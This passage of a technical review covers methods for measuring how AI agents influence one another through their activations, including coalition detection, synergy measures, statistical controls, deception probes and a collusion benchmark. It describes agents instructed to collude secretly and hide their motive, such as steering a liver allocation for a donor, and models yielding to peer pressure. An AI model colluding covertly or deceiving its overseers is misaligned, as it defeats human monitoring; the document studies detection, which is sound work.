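When more than two agents interact, a researcher may want to know which ones share information with each other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) proposes a way to find "coalitions", which it defines as sets of agents whose internal states depend more on one another than on those of the remaining agents.

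One method records each agent's hidden state (its activations) on many samples and estimates the mutual information between every pair of agents. It treats the results as a network, with agents as points and mutual information as the strength of the links. It then looks for the split into two groups that cuts the least link strength relative to the total strength of each group. Without adjusting for total strength, the best split would often just separate one weakly connected agent from the rest.

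Checking every possible split is slow for large groups, so they use a standard shortcut called spectral partitioning. With D as the diagonal matrix of each agent's total link strength, they compute

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix, and take the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. It contains one number per agent. Agents with positive numbers form one group and agents with negative numbers form the other. Repeating the procedure within each group finds smaller ones.

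For example, suppose that among four agents, A and B share 0.9 bits, C and D share 0.9 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits. The eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), so the method separates A and B from C and D. This split cuts 0.4 of the 2.2 bits in the table, or 18%. Splitting the agents into A and C against B and D would cut 91%.

The average link within groups is nine times as strong as the average link between them. Berg and colleagues call this ratio R. The method returns a split even when R is close to 1, in which case the groups mean little.

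The main experiment used twelve agents, each a small network trained by reinforcement learning. They were divided into three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. In every episode, each agent received a label identifying it, a target shared with its group and another shared with its pair. It then chose one of four actions and earned a reward for matching its group and its pair. The agents didn't exchange messages.

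After 20,000 episodes, the first split kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups partway through training, rewards dipped briefly and returned to normal, but the shared information reorganised. The method found the new groups in all five runs.

The inputs alone could explain these results. Each target has four possible values. If the targets are drawn at random and independently, the inputs of two agents in the same pair share 4 bits, those of agents in the same group but different pairs share 2 bits, and those of agents in different groups share none. The method found the same hierarchy in the hidden states. After the swap, the two agents presumably began to receive their new groups' targets, which would also reorganise the shared information. Since an agent's entire input consists of its identity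 label and two targets, conditioning on the targets would remove all dependence between agents' hidden states. Measuring untrained agents on the same inputs would show how much of the pattern comes from learning to coordinate.

Berg and colleagues also ran a control to check that the method doesn't just group agents that behave alike. They trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed on about 98% of their actions, and clustering the agents by their actions recovered the three groups perfectly. The table of shared information showed no groups, with R at 1.01. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that their method detects genuine coupling.

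But during this measurement, each agent received its own independent random input. Two frozen networks with independent inputs have independent hidden states no matter what they have learned, so the true mutual information was zero. When the researchers gave all the agents the same inputs, the three groups reappeared. The reinforcement-learning agents received their shared targets while the researchers measured them. The difference between the two experiments may therefore come from the inputs rather than from coupling. Measuring both sets of agents on the same kind of input would be a fairer test. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from common input.

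The language-model experiment in the same paper is easy to misread as a study of interacting models. No models exchanged messages in it. A single small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read short descriptions of four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The researchers recorded the vector at each name in layer 14 of 28 and treated the four names as agents. They used five sets of 200 prompts for each kind of description:

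| What the prompts describe | Split that the researchers looked for | Sets in which the method found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | The teams | 5 of 5 |
| One team of four | Two teams of two, as a baseline | 1 of 5 |
| Two teams implied only by who works with whom | The implied teams | 5 of 5 |
| Two teams whose members are then reassigned | The new teams | 5 of 5 |
| Team names that contradict who works together | The named teams | 5 of 5 |
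| Alice works with Carol, while Bob and Dave each work alone | Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave | 5 of 5 |

This is unlikely to be luck, since four people can be split into pairs in only three ways. The split also contains information that the total shared information misses, because the groups changed across the three conditions that tested labels against interactions while the total stayed almost the same (3.49 to 3.81).

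The differences behind the splits are small, though. For two named teams, R was about 1.09, compared with 1.00 for one team of four. "Coalition" may also be the wrong word for these groups, because in the last row of the table the method puts Bob and Dave together even though they work with nobody. The method has to put them in some group, and they may share information only because the prompts describe them in similar terms.

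Word order is another possible explanation. In the example prompts, teammates' names appear close together, as in "Alice and Bob". The researchers randomised which team comes first, but this keeps teammates' names close together. A prompt that places teammates' names apart would help to separate the two explanations.

Berg and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that the method works on language-model representations, not that one model contains coalitions, and they suggest using the method to flag cases for closer inspection. The same mathematics would work for models that interact. The hard part would be the controls, because models in a conversation can't have independent inputs.

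### Looking for synergy in a group

A table of pairwise information cannot reveal information that appears only when variables are considered together. In the exclusive-or example, any two of X₁, X₂ and Y share no information, so the table would contain only zeros. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for this kind of joint information in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents.

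In each round of a guessing game, every agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so it helps if some adjust more than others.

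Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added to the second an instruction to think about what others might guess. The share of groups that reached the target did not differ significantly between the prompts.

His analysis used time-delayed mutual information, which relates values in one round to values in the next. Let Vₜ be the group's total error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ the amount by which agent k's guess differs from an equal share of the target. One measure was

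S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive S means the group's error predicts its own future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. A negative S is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. If the group's error and all ten agents each carry the same 1 bit about the next round, S is 1 − 10 = −9, which would hide a good deal of synergy.

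The other main measure applied partial information decomposition to pairs of agents. It divided the information that two agents' current guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts: two parts that are each unique to one agent, a redundant part that both carry, and a synergistic part that only the two together carry.

Short, noisy records can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compared the results with several null models, which generate the data expected without coordination. For one, he shuffled blocks of rounds to break the link between past and future. For another, he swapped guesses among the agents within each round to remove any stable roles. He also simulated agents that searched mechanically for the target and ignored one another.

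The measure S gave mixed results. Only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the pooled test over all groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. These results are hard to reconcile, because a weak effect present in many groups should push the share of significant groups above 5%. A separate test on bias-corrected values was positive for all three prompts, though only narrowly for the third (p = 0.02).

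The pairwise measure did better. About 32% of groups were individually significant: 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others. But these figures depend on sorting the guesses into two bins. When Riedl used three bins, the conclusion depended almost entirely on what he subtracted as a baseline:

| Prompt | p-value after removing time trends | p-value after removing simulated mechanical search |
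|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Every prompt except the third appears to produce synergy with one baseline, but only the third does with the other. Riedl considers the simulated search the stricter test and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That may be right, since mechanical search more realistically represents agents that don't coordinate. Still, the claim that thinking about others produces synergy then rests largely on a p-value of 0.025 from one of several possible analyses.

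He has stronger evidence that the third prompt made groups more predictable. He detected significant information about the group's next error in the guesses of three agents only with this prompt. But the guesses of all three carried hardly more information than those of the best two, so he attributes the stability to alignment between pairs rather than synergy among three.

The results are also relevant to the conditioning problem. The agents never communicated, but they all read the same feedback, which depended on everyone's guesses. Each agent's next guess depended only on its own prompt, its history and random sampling. Any coordination between the agents therefore had to happen through the words "too high" and "too low".

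Riedl analysed the agents' guesses, not their activations, so his results describe their behaviour. A researcher could apply the method to activations by replacing each guess with a measure such as a probe score for each agent at each turn. The researcher would also need a group-level quantity to predict and a null model of agents that respond to the conversation without coordinating. That null model is much harder to write for free-form text than for a number game.

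### Whether emergence requires synergy

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. It proposes that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

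A clear advantage of the proposal is that it forces researchers to say what the parts are, what outcome they are predicting and over what period. The guessing game is Riedl and Rosas's main example of language models working in groups, but they also discuss work inside single models. In that work, researchers treated attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, as the parts, and measured each head's activity by the size of its output at each token. Pairs of heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while pairs in early and late layers were mostly redundant. Untrained networks lacked this pattern, and disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant heads did.

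The same analysis could pair a head in model A with a head in model B. The researcher would first have to decide which of A's tokens correspond in time to which of B's, since the two models don't process the conversation in sync.

However, synergy leaves out a lot as a definition of emergence. When two copies of Claude drift together toward cosmic unity, the state of either one predicts well where the conversation is going. The information they carry is largely redundant, so the drift might not count as emergent even if neither copy would have reached that state alone. By contrast, a single exclusive-or gate has as much synergy as its output allows. Riedl and Rosas require synergy but do not claim that it is sufficient, so they need not count the gate as emergent, but they might still have to exclude the drift. It seems more useful to treat synergy as one kind of pattern that models can share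 than as a test that every claim about interaction must pass.

Researchers also disagree about how to calculate it. For two sources, the data give the information each source carries alone and the information they carry together. That makes three known quantities, but the decomposition has four unknown parts. Researchers therefore have to add a rule that defines one of the parts, usually redundancy, and the answer depends on the rule they choose.

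An AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, shows how much this matters. With two independent coin flips as inputs, each input alone carries 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together carry 0.811 bits. If r is the redundant part, each input has 0.311 − r bits of unique information, which leaves

synergy = 0.811 − r − 2 × (0.311 − r) = 0.189 + r

A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes r 0.311 and the synergy 0.5 bits. One could instead argue that two independent coin flips have nothing in common and set r to 0, which gives a synergy of 0.189 bits. Riedl and Rosas use a different method, which measures how much one could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone, and get 0.311 bits. All three values describe the same gate, and more data would not settle which is right.

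Riedl and Rosas accept that some of the properties people want from such a rule are incompatible and that no rule is best for every purpose. They recommend naming the rule used and repeating the analysis with one from a different family. They also warn that synergy in observed data doesn't establish its cause, so showing that a feature of the interaction produces synergy requires an experiment that randomly varies that feature.

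### Why activations are hard to measure this way

Activations add a practical problem, because they have thousands of dimensions and experiments rarely have more than a few hundred runs. Estimates of mutual information from small samples are biased upward. If a researcher sorts each of two unrelated variables into k equally full bins and has N samples, the estimate will be too high by roughly

(k − 1)² / (2N × 0.693) bits

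With 8 bins and 200 samples, as in the language-model experiment by Berg and colleagues, this bias comes to about 0.18 bits. Their average estimate per pair was about 0.19 bits for prompts that described one team of four, so much of that figure may be bias. The bias raises the estimates for all pairs by a similar amount, so it can't easily explain why the method found the correct teams, but it would pull R toward 1.

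They applied the bins to single neurons and averaged over sampled pairs, which keeps the bias manageable but misses information spread across several neurons. Treating the whole activation vector as one variable makes the bias much worse. In 200 runs, every vector will be unique, so each run gets its own bin. The estimated mutual information is then log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, even if A and B took part in unrelated conversations.

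Larger groups of agents are also harder to analyse. Riedl and Rosas note that the number of parts in a full decomposition grows so quickly that it becomes intractable with six or more sources. Researchers therefore tend to analyse pairs or triplets and combine the results, which misses any information that only a larger group carries. For example, this approach would miss a secret split into four shares if all four were needed to recover it.

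It is best to reduce each agent's activations to a few scores before estimating anything, and to choose those scores on separate data. The conditions should also have the same number of runs and bins, so that the estimation bias is similar in each. Synergy needs particular care because calculating it involves subtracting several estimates, each with its own error.

Riedl and Rosas recommend testing the whole procedure on artificial data with a known answer. For A and B, the researcher could run two tests, each with as many runs as in the real data. The first would replace the real scores with a bit that both agents read, and the procedure should find about 1 bit of shared information between the agents. The second would replace the scores with two shares of a secret, and the procedure should find about 1 bit of synergy about the secret. If it finds substantial synergy in the first test, the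 researcher shouldn't trust it on real activations.

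## Testing whether a difference is real and whether it matters

Suppose B scores higher along some direction in live runs than with a substitute partner. The gap could be due to chance, especially if the researcher tried many measures before finding it. It could also be real but have no effect on B's behavior. Statistical tests can address the role of chance, but finding out whether the gap affects behavior requires experiments that change B's activations.

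### Why the conversation is the unit

Twenty conversations of 50 turns give 1,000 activation vectors, but far fewer independent observations. Turns from one conversation share a venue list, a partner and everything the models have written so far. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is the share of all variation that lies between conversations and not within them. With N turns in total and m turns per conversation, the effective number of observations is

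N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, this gives 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64 independent observations. A researcher who treats the turns as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about four, so a difference that looks like four standard errors is really about one. Making the conversations longer hardly helps, because the figure would never rise above about 67. Forty conversations of 25 turns contain the same amount of text but are equivalent to about 122 independent observations.

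The simplest solution is to average each conversation into one number and compare those numbers. Another is to resample whole conversations. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) studied debates between three copies of a model and computed their error margins by redrawing the set of questions 2,000 times, keeping all the observations from each question together. For an edited replay, the original and edited transcripts should be treated as one unit, which gives one difference per conversation.

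Agents in the same conversation aren't independent either. Batra and colleagues applied the same formula to the three debaters, using the correlation between their correctness as ρ. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds.

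Some groupings are easy to miss. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on facts that often involved the same country or city. Resampling individual records gave one of its main results a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.92. Resampling the countries and cities instead widened the interval to 0.67 to 0.92, because the 54 records involved only 18 places. For B, several conversations about the same venue list would form such a group.

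### The cost of searching

A sparse autoencoder might have 65,536 features. If a researcher tests each one at the 0.05 level, about 3,277 will appear to differ between live and solo runs even if none do. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00000076 and keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%.

This is so strict that it will miss many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Batra and colleagues used, limits the share of false findings instead. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k / 65,536, and accepts the first k features. If 200 features pass, the threshold is about 0.00015, and the researcher should expect up to ten of them to be false.

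A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. To compare live and solo runs, the researcher shuffles the two labels among whole conversations, recomputes the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a difference) / (1 + number of shuffles)

To test a pattern shared between A and B, the researcher shuffles partners, pairing A's scores from one conversation with B's scores at the same turn of another conversation that used the same venue list. The shared information should fall if it depended on the real pairing. A significant result may still reflect only the transcript that A and B share.

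If a study has only ten live and ten solo conversations, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so no p-value can be below about 0.000005. That is above the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features, so no feature could pass, however large its difference. The researcher would need at least twelve conversations of each kind. A less demanding option is to compare the largest real difference across all features with the largest in each shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues did for layers.

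These corrections only work if they count everything the researcher tried, including layers, token positions and ways of averaging. Keeping count is hard, so it is safer to choose the measure on some conversations and test it once on others. Batra and colleagues selected candidates on half of their questions and confirmed them on the other half. Ni and Zou made sure that no country or city linking the two steps of a fact appeared in both their development and test data.

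Testing whether a finding holds more widely requires a different kind of conversation, not just new conversations of the same kind. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a component that a published study had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the preceding token. On 150 texts from a broad collection, the component attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases. A direction found in conversations about venues therefore needs to be tested on another task, such as choosing a supplier.

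Pre-registration means writing down the measure, the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting the test data. Ni and Zou did this thoroughly in a study of whether a model that goes along with a wrong majority still represents the basis of its own answer. They used two-step facts such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The model answered alone, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain, the intermediate step. Ni and Zou then measured how often "Spain" was still among the top 100 words decodable from the model's middle or late layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country.

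In runs where the model gave in, the result was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fourteen of the 15 registered tests still succeeded after corrections for grouping and multiple tests.

The size of these effects depends heavily on how many of the top words are counted. Ni and Zou had planned to count only the top ten, but changed this to 100 when the stricter rule selected no layers in the development data. With the top ten, the figure would have been 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the other three models. The change doesn't invalidate the result, since they made it before the test and disclosed it, but the low top-ten figures mean that the premise is often only faintly readable.

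In an earlier version, they also tried to read the model's original choice of a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed. To test it, they told the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own choice. The method did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, so its low success rate among models that gave in was no evidence that they had truly changed their minds. A study that reports no difference between live and solo runs should include a similar test on a case where a difference certainly exists.

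### Baselines that expose an empty method

A method can also give reliable results that have little to do with the property of interest. One way to check for this is to apply the method to cases where that property is absent.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with random labels. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, so "cat" might have label 12 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

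| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network does almost as well when the labels are meaningless. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

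Two papers raise reasonable objections to selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task as too trivial, since a look-up table solves it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so the control score must depend partly on the model, not only on how much the probe can memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a model genuinely encodes a property, which seems too strong given these results.

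The idea is still useful for B. The researcher gives each conversation a random label, trains a probe on some turns from each conversation and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, it is using features that identify individual conversations, and any split that puts turns from the same conversation in both the training and test sets will overstate a probe's accuracy.

Untrained networks provide another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for multiple tests. The 2025 paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some components of the activations still correlated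 with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The paper acknowledges that the correlations would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. An effect is harder to judge when it is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with "awful".

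The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomised versions of itself. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Randomising only one block of the network instead takes less compute.

The researcher can replay the live and solo transcripts through a copy of B with random weights. If a probe separates the two kinds of transcript as well from the copy's activations as from B's, differences in length or vocabulary are enough to explain its success, and the result is weak evidence of anything B learned to compute.

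*The Dead Salmons* argues that most fixes for these problems so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is a fair answer to the objection that better methods will make a statistical overhaul unnecessary, although it doesn't show that one framework will suit every method.

### What a good AUROC can hide

Suppose a probe on B's activations is meant to flag conversations in which B deceives the user. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, it catches 45% of deceptive ones. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is about 0.94, which sounds excellent even though the probe misses 55% of deceptive conversations at that threshold.

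Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 45 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 1,044 flagged conversations, or about 4%, are deceptive. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common deception is.

Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a strict threshold. If 6% of harmless conversations score above every deceptive one and the other 94% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.94, yet a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations would catch no deceptive ones. Studies should therefore report recall at a low false-alarm rate, along with the number of harmless conversations used to set the threshold. With 500 harmless conversations, the five highest-scoring ones determine the 1% threshold.

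A low false-alarm rate per turn can still mean a high rate per conversation. If each turn in a harmless 50-turn conversation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of such conversations would have at least one.

A probe whose alarms are correct 4% of the time could still help people decide which transcripts to read first, since a flagged conversation is about 43 times as likely to be deceptive as the average one. It would be a poor basis for shutting agents down automatically.

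### Copying activations between runs

None of this shows that B uses what the probe detects. Suppose B recommends Lisbon after talking to A but Oslo when it works alone. To find out whether a particular activation vector contributes to this difference, a researcher can copy it from one run into the other, which is called activation patching:

1. Choose a live run and a solo run with the same venue list. Both end in "The venue I recommend is".
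2. In each run, compute the preference m = log p(Lisbon) − log p(Oslo).
3. Process the solo text again, but at one layer replace the vector at the last token with the vector from the live run. Let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Compute (m patched − m solo) / (m live − m solo), the share of the gap that the copied vector closes.
5. Repeat this for other layers and pairs of runs, and then copy vectors from solo runs into live ones.

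Suppose m is −2 in the solo run, +2 in the live run, and +1 when a vector from the live run is copied into the solo run. The copied vector closes 75% of the gap, so it is largely sufficient to produce the live preference in the solo text. If copying a solo vector into the live run removes the preference, the live vector it replaced was necessary for that preference.

Either result can occur without the other. If the preference is present at two tokens and either is enough, copying one of them into the solo run will produce it, but replacing one in the live run won't remove it. If B needs both tokens, copying one won't produce the preference, but replacing one will remove it.

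The layer also affects what the result means. In the last layer, the vector at the last token determines the next word, so copying it always closes the whole gap, whatever caused the difference. In an early layer, copying it may do nothing because later layers take in the rest of the text again. It is more useful to find the layer in between where copying the vector starts to close the gap.

### Removing and adding a direction

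A whole vector contains much more than the property of interest, including the city B is about to name. For a narrower test, the researcher edits only one direction. Let u be a direction of length 1, such as the normalised difference of means, and let s be the average solo vector. The edits are

remove: h′ = h − ((h − s) · u) u

add: h′ = h + αu

The first sets B's position along u to the solo average. Setting it to zero instead can be much more disruptive. If solo runs average 6 along u and a live run is at 7, setting the position to zero moves the vector seven times as far as necessary and may leave B in a state that never occurs normally.

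| Edit | If the recommendation changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove u in live runs | The live preference depends on u | B doesn't use u, or something else can do the same job |
| Add u in solo runs | Moving B along u is enough at that strength | B doesn't use u, the layer or strength is wrong, or something else is also needed |

The middle column assumes that an unrelated edit of the same size has no such effect. A large enough edit in any direction disrupts a network, and B might recommend Lisbon only because it was disrupted. The minimum control is therefore to subtract a random vector of the same length as the part that the real edit removed. Removing B's component along a random direction would change the vector too little, because in 4,096 dimensions that component is typically only about 1/64 of the vector's length.

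Random directions are also a weak control, because later layers probably respond more to directions along which activations normally vary, and a random vector mostly has little overlap with those. A stricter control is the difference in activations between two random groups of solo runs, or a direction for an unrelated topic, scaled to the same length as the direction being tested.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how much controls can change the reading of a result. The researchers used activations from late in a model's reasoning to predict how decisively it would choose an action. Their predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. When they added a direction associated with a particular action at the same place, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction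 of equal magnitude. The researchers note that these edits couldn't control the model's choice, but that this doesn't show the model ignores the information.

Redundancy is a common reason for removal to fail. *The Dead Salmons* cites work on the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. B's recommendation may therefore stay the same when the researcher removes a direction, even if that direction contributes to it in every normal run.

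### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

A successful intervention can also mislead, because a patch along one direction can activate a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues first described this problem in 2023.

For example, suppose we look at two numbers in B's vector at the last token. The first is 1 in live runs and 0 in solo runs, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both, although raising it would make B favour Lisbon. B's actual preference for Lisbon arises when later layers take in A's messages, and depends on neither number.

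Copying the whole live vector, (1, 0), into the solo run correctly has no effect. But if the researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the solo vector changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The increase in the second number makes B favour Lisbon. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries A's influence, even though it combines a number B ignores with one that normally stays the same.

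A random direction wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would barely change the second number, but two other checks would. The first is to patch the whole vector. Here that does nothing while the partial patch works, which should make the researcher suspicious. The second is to use the novelty scores described earlier, which could flag the patched vector because it lies outside the normal range of both live and solo runs. The risk of this mistake is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because that search favours these combinations.

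Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond single directions. According to *The Dead Salmons*, methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm can succeed even on random networks, and exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Causal experiments therefore also need the random-network baseline.

### Experiments on debate and peer pressure

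Three 2026 studies have intervened on the activations of models under the influence of other models' messages.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice questions that it could answer confidently by itself. They then added arguments that three other models had written in advance, all for the same wrong answer. Their main measure counts a question as lost if the model's activation in layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the right one. By this measure, the model lost 76% of questions when given the arguments. It lost 46% when given an equally long message from one insistent user, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

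They copied the last-token vector from runs without the arguments into runs with them, and measured how much of the lost probability of the correct answer returned:

| Layer of the patch | Share of the lost probability restored |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 |
| 14 | 38% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 18 and above | About 97% |

This is good evidence that the peers' answer reaches the last token between layers 14 and 18. The near-complete recovery above layer 18 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a late enough patch must restore the original answer.

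Their other edits are harder to interpret. Resetting the 100 sparse autoencoder features that had changed most to their normal values lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points but raised that of the correct answer by only 3.5. Subtracting four times the difference of means lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the correct answer by 10.5. In both cases, most of the lost probability went to the other two wrong answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peer pressure mainly suppresses the features involved in ordinary reasoning. Resetting only the features that had fallen produced most of the effect of resetting all 100, which supports this view. But an edit that simply damages the model could also spread probability over the other answers, and they report no random edit of equal size in the main text.

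Batra and colleagues worked with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their control condition removed the other agents' messages but kept the question, the agent's previous answer and the number of rounds. In one experiment, they described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and separately gave it a strong or poor track record. A probe on Qwen's activations distinguished the professor from the ordinary person with an AUROC of 0.85. But changing the peer's status shifted Qwen's preference toward the peer's answer by only 0.08 on the log-probability scale, compared with 0.56 for changing the peer's track record.

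They then swapped activations between runs with different descriptions, at the last token of the last layer. A full swap there must reproduce the other run's preference, so it adds nothing to the comparison of descriptions. They also scaled the two activation differences to equal length, which was more useful. The effect of track record was then about four times that of status for Qwen, down from seven, and about 1.4 times for Gemma, down from 2.4. Part of the original gap apparently came from the sizes of the activation differences.

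They also tested whether attention to the peers' messages was necessary for the peers' influence, by blocking every later token from attending to those messages. Setting the effect of replacing a message with neutral filler at 100%, they found that blocking removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A figure above 100% suggests that blocking did more than remove the message. The figure for Qwen is probably lower because 24 of its 32 layers pass information forward in a running state that an attention block doesn't affect. Researchers who rely on blocking alone could underestimate a partner's influence in models of this type.

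Ni and Zou tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer after a model had given in. They added a direction for the missing link, such as Spain, at the point where the model began its answer. They then counted how often the model's most likely next word became the start of its original answer.

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The original link | 41% | 19% |
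| An unrelated link | 8% | 9% |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

The comparison with an unrelated link makes this more convincing than a random control alone would. The comparison is strongest for the smaller Qwen model, because the error margins for the two links meet in the larger one. The same edit didn't work in Llama or in Gemma, where it did no better than an unrelated link. The technique itself did work in those models, since adding a direction for the original answer restored that answer in 66 to 98% of cases across all four models. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results and describe the experiment as exploratory, so the figures for the original link may be somewhat too high.

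All three studies edited activations while a model processed a fixed text, so they measured the effect on a single answer. In a live conversation, an edit to B would change B's messages, A's replies and everything that follows. Lee and colleagues propose steering one or both agents in such conversations to stop them from amplifying each other's harmful content, but report no experiments. To run one, a researcher could apply the edit throughout many conversations, apply a random edit of the same size in others, and compare how the two sets end.

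## Detecting collusion from several models' activations

Researchers have developed activation measurements further for collusion than for any other kind of interaction between models. An operator who runs all the agents in a system can record each one's activations and look for signs that some are secretly working together, even if their messages look innocent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, NARCBench, and a statistical framework, HELIOS. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the paper's latest version, which covers four models. An April version covered one model and reported different figures.

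HELIOS counts two or more agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and then all take a harmful action that seems to follow from the communication. The agents' intentions don't matter. A stricter definition would also require that removing a message would have prevented the action. Rose and colleagues don't use it because an operator often can't rerun a conversation to check.

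### The benchmark

The main part of NARCBench has 50 scenarios in 17 domains, including medicine, finance and the military. Four agents form a committee, discuss two options in public for three rounds and then vote. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver.

Each scenario has a collusion run and a control run. In the collusion run, two of the four agents receive private instructions to push for a particular option and hide the reason. In the hospital scenario, the reason is that the largest donor wants the patient with the weaker medical case to get the liver. The two agents first agree on an approach in a private channel. In the control run, all four agents have honest instructions and no private channel.

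The researchers took several precautions against superficial clues. The same four names appear in both runs of a scenario, some honest agents have forceful personalities, and some colluders are told to be low-key. All four agents read the same prompt before the final vote. But the colluders' private instructions remain in their contexts and can affect every later activation. Another 2026 study, discussed in the next section, found that published detectors mostly respond to these instructions.

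Agents don't always follow instructions, so Rose and colleagues kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination. This left 36 of the 50 collusion runs.

Two sets of unfamiliar tasks test whether a detector works outside committees. One set covers six kinds of work: reviewing code, recommending stocks, releasing software, editing a knowledge base, reviewing research and reporting news. Each kind has six scenarios, again run with and without collusion, for 72 runs in total. A run counts as collusion if agents attempted it, even if they failed. In the code reviews, for example, the honest agents almost always caught the flaw the colluders had planted.

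The other set has 20 sessions of a game in which two agents hide their coordination by passing information through remarks that resemble the other players' casual conversation. Each session has a control run in which nobody colludes.

### From activations to an alarm

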